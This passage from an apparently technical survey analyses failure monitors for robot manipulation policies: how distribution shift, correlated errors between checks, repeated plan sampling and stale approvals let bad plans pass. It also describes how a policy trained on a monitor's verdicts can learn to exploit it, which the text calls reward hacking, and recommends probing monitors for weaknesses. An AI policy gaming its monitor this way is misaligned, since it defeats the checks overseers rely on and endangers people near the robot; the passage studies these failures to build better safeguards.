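| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

SAFE did worst on the real robot with π0. The first column implies that about 58% of those runs failed. If SAFE's alarms were at least as accurate as random ones, an F1 of 0.41 would mean it caught only 26% to 32% of the failures. The estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over nine alarm settings. The scores also come only from changed conditions, so they don't show how much the changes contributed to SAFE's poor performance.

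For that robot, altered runs helped much more in training than in setting the threshold. A new threshold can correct scores that have all moved up or down, but if good and bad runs get similar scores, the monitor needs new training. Even with altered runs in both steps, SAFECAST's alarms have no strict guarantee in a new setting. Rajaprakash and colleagues assume only that the altered runs resemble later conditions more closely than the original runs do, not that the two sets are exchangeable.

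A shifted camera image can also weaken a monitor. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image, as if someone had knocked the camera, instead of covering part of it, their classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.69 without retraining. Training on recordings from the new setting may help with such changes. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, an early test of MiniGPT-4, reports that a handful could be enough to train an accurate detector, although transfer between settings was poor. The model handled reworded instructions better than visual changes.

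Retraining the policy also changes the plans it produces, even in the same room, so the monitor needs recalibrating. UPS recalibrated its monitor after its policy had learned from corrections.

Some monitors adjust their thresholds as they work. Under Jadhav and colleagues' rule, each successful run that triggers a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045. If a new lamp raises every score by 0.2, five such runs correct the error. But a successful run without an alarm lowers the threshold by only 0.005, so correcting for a new camera position that lowers every score by 0.2 takes 40 such runs. The monitor may miss many failures in the meantime. If only the scores of bad plans fall, the rule doesn't correct for it at all, because it adjusts the threshold only after successful runs.

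The policy tends to get worse at the same time as its monitor. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* cites tests in which VLAs performed poorly when objects and lighting changed. If 5% of 1,000 plans are bad and the monitor misses 10% of the bad ones, it approves five bad plans. If the robot moves to a new kitchen where 30% of its plans are bad and the monitor misses 40% of those, it approves 120 bad plans out of 1,000.

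A planner can still be reliable after it loses the guarantee. CoFineLLM's planner stayed above its 95% target in a new simulated setting without recalibration. A team has to label some plans from the new setting to find out whether its own planner is still reliable there.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious remedy. If each monitor misses 10% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same plans, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

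$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is each monitor's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to raise the joint rate from 1% to 2.8%.

Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the errors of their 13 models overlap. For each pair, they divided the number of attempts that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, and this ratio averaged 0.28. Based on the published figures, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o were both wrong on roughly 12% of attempts, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. Gemini and Gemma, both from Google, were both wrong on about 11%, compared with 6%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.2, though they combine missed failures with false alarms.

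A majority vote among the three best models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. All three models had to judge contact from the same images, where the decisive detail may cover a few dozen pixels, so combining their judgments couldn't supply the missing evidence.

The largest overlap, 0.82, was between RoboFAC and ViFailback, another specialised detector. They were built from different base models, but both labelled almost everything a failure, so they misjudged the same successes. A shared bias can therefore matter as much as a shared base model. Agreement bias is a similar problem because it affects models from several companies.

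A monitor can also share the policy's blind spots, which makes it likely to fail in the situations the policy handles badly. A classifier like SAFE takes the policy's hidden features as input. If those features are nearly the same for a full cup and an empty one, the classifier can't learn that the full one needs more care. Similarly, recordings of the policy may not include any spills, and a world model trained on them would then have little basis for predicting one.

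Checks that use different evidence should share fewer errors. For example, a team could combine a VLM that judges the grasp with a reachability check on the arm's path. But a second check helps only with failures it can detect. The reachability check would approve any plan that puts the robot's fingers in the water without a dangerous collision, so the pair would miss exactly as many of these plans as the VLM alone. A team therefore needs to test both checks on the same bad plans and count how many plans both miss for each kind of failure.

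### Drawing plans until one passes

Each new plan a robot generates after a rejection gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If the monitor approves 5% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% for ten bad plans and 92% for 50.

How far the robot can trust an approval also depends on the policy. If the robot executes the first plan that passes, the chance that this plan is bad is

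$$\frac{(1-q)\,m}{(1-q)\,m + q\,g}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the policy's plans that are good, $m$ is the chance that a bad plan passes, and $g$ is the chance that a good one passes. The table uses 5% for $m$ and 90% for $g$.

| Share of the policy's plans that are good | Chance that the approved plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 0% | 100% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. If the policy can't produce a good plan, every approval is a mistake, and a robot that keeps sampling plans without a limit will eventually get a bad one approved.

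These figures would change if the monitor's errors were related. If a world model always predicts a clean grasp for a certain cup, the monitor may approve all ten bad plans. If it makes this mistake for 5% of cups and none for the others, the chance that at least one bad plan passes stays at 5%, but extra samples won't reveal the error.

Choosing the plan with the highest score causes a similar problem, because the monitor has often overrated that plan. Suppose ten plans are equally bad and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top plan will look about 0.15 better than it is, or about 0.25 better if there are 100 plans.

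Training the policy on the monitor's verdicts makes this selection stronger. If 100 of a policy's 1,000 plans are bad and the monitor rejects 95, training may remove the kinds of plan it rejects. The robot is then safer, but the monitor misses all five bad plans that remain. Further training may even make those plans more common, because they earn approval. Researchers call this reward hacking, since the policy gets a better score without doing the task better. Wan and colleagues recommend deliberately searching for a monitor's weaknesses to test how easily a policy could exploit it in this way.

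A lenient verdict can also stop an agent from learning. Andrade and colleagues had a web agent retry tasks after reflecting on a verifier's verdicts. Its success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds with verdicts from the benchmark's own checking program, and by up to 10 points with verdicts from the two-step method. With an ordinary VLM's verdicts, the agent soon stopped improving because wrong approvals gave it no reason to change its approach, not because it was exploiting the VLM.

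Engineers can limit the damage from repeated sampling by fixing the number of plans drawn per decision and calibrating on the whole batch. With ten plans per decision, they would record 19 decisions in which every plan was bad, take the lowest badness score from each, and set the threshold at the lowest of those 19 scores. In a new decision of the same kind, the chance that any of the ten plans passes is then at most 5%, even if the errors on those plans are related. This threshold will be stricter than one for single plans, so the robot will call a person about more good plans. Yuan and colleagues also calibrate on all ten plans together. They calibrate on whole tasks too, because each choice affects what the robot sees next.

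Real task outcomes are harder for a policy to exploit during training than a monitor's verdicts. *CalVLA* (2026) uses these outcomes to train a VLA's confidence in its own actions, without a separate detector. It recommends evaluating this confidence together with the robot's performance, because a policy could look well calibrated by predicting its failures accurately, without failing any less. A team that trains on a monitor's verdicts should reserve a second monitor for testing.

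### Approval for a scene that has changed

A monitor judges a plan using the image it received, so it can approve a plan that becomes bad when the scene changes. FOREWARN takes nearly four seconds to choose a plan, and the plan takes another four to run, so the image is about eight seconds old by the end. In that time, a person could walk across the room and reach for the cup.

If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a time $T$ is

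$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If one such change happens per minute on average, the chance of one within eight seconds is about 12%. If the robot also waits 15 seconds for a supervisor to approve the plan, the chance rises to 32%. A supervisor's approval can therefore go out of date too, even if it was right when given.

A faster monitor shortens only part of this delay, because the plan still takes time to run. Running less of the plan before checking again helps more, though very short plans are hard to judge. Approval can also come with conditions. For the cup, it might hold only while the cup stays where it was and nobody comes within reach of the arm. A simple program could check both conditions just before the arm moves and throughout the movement.

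*Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution* describes a system in which a VLM writes a plan, the conditions that must hold while the robot carries it out, and a fallback action in case they don't. While the robot moves, the system keeps forecasting whether any condition will soon fail. If it is confident enough that one will, it stops the robot and starts the fallback.

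Such forecasts have to come early because, as Mahato and Ren note, a run can begin reasonably, drift after a visual change, and become impossible to save before the actions look obviously wrong. The conditions also cover only the changes that the VLM listed. If someone fills the cup while the robot is waiting for approval, both conditions still hold, because the cup is in the same place and nobody is near the arm when it moves. But a safe way to carry an empty cup may now spill water.
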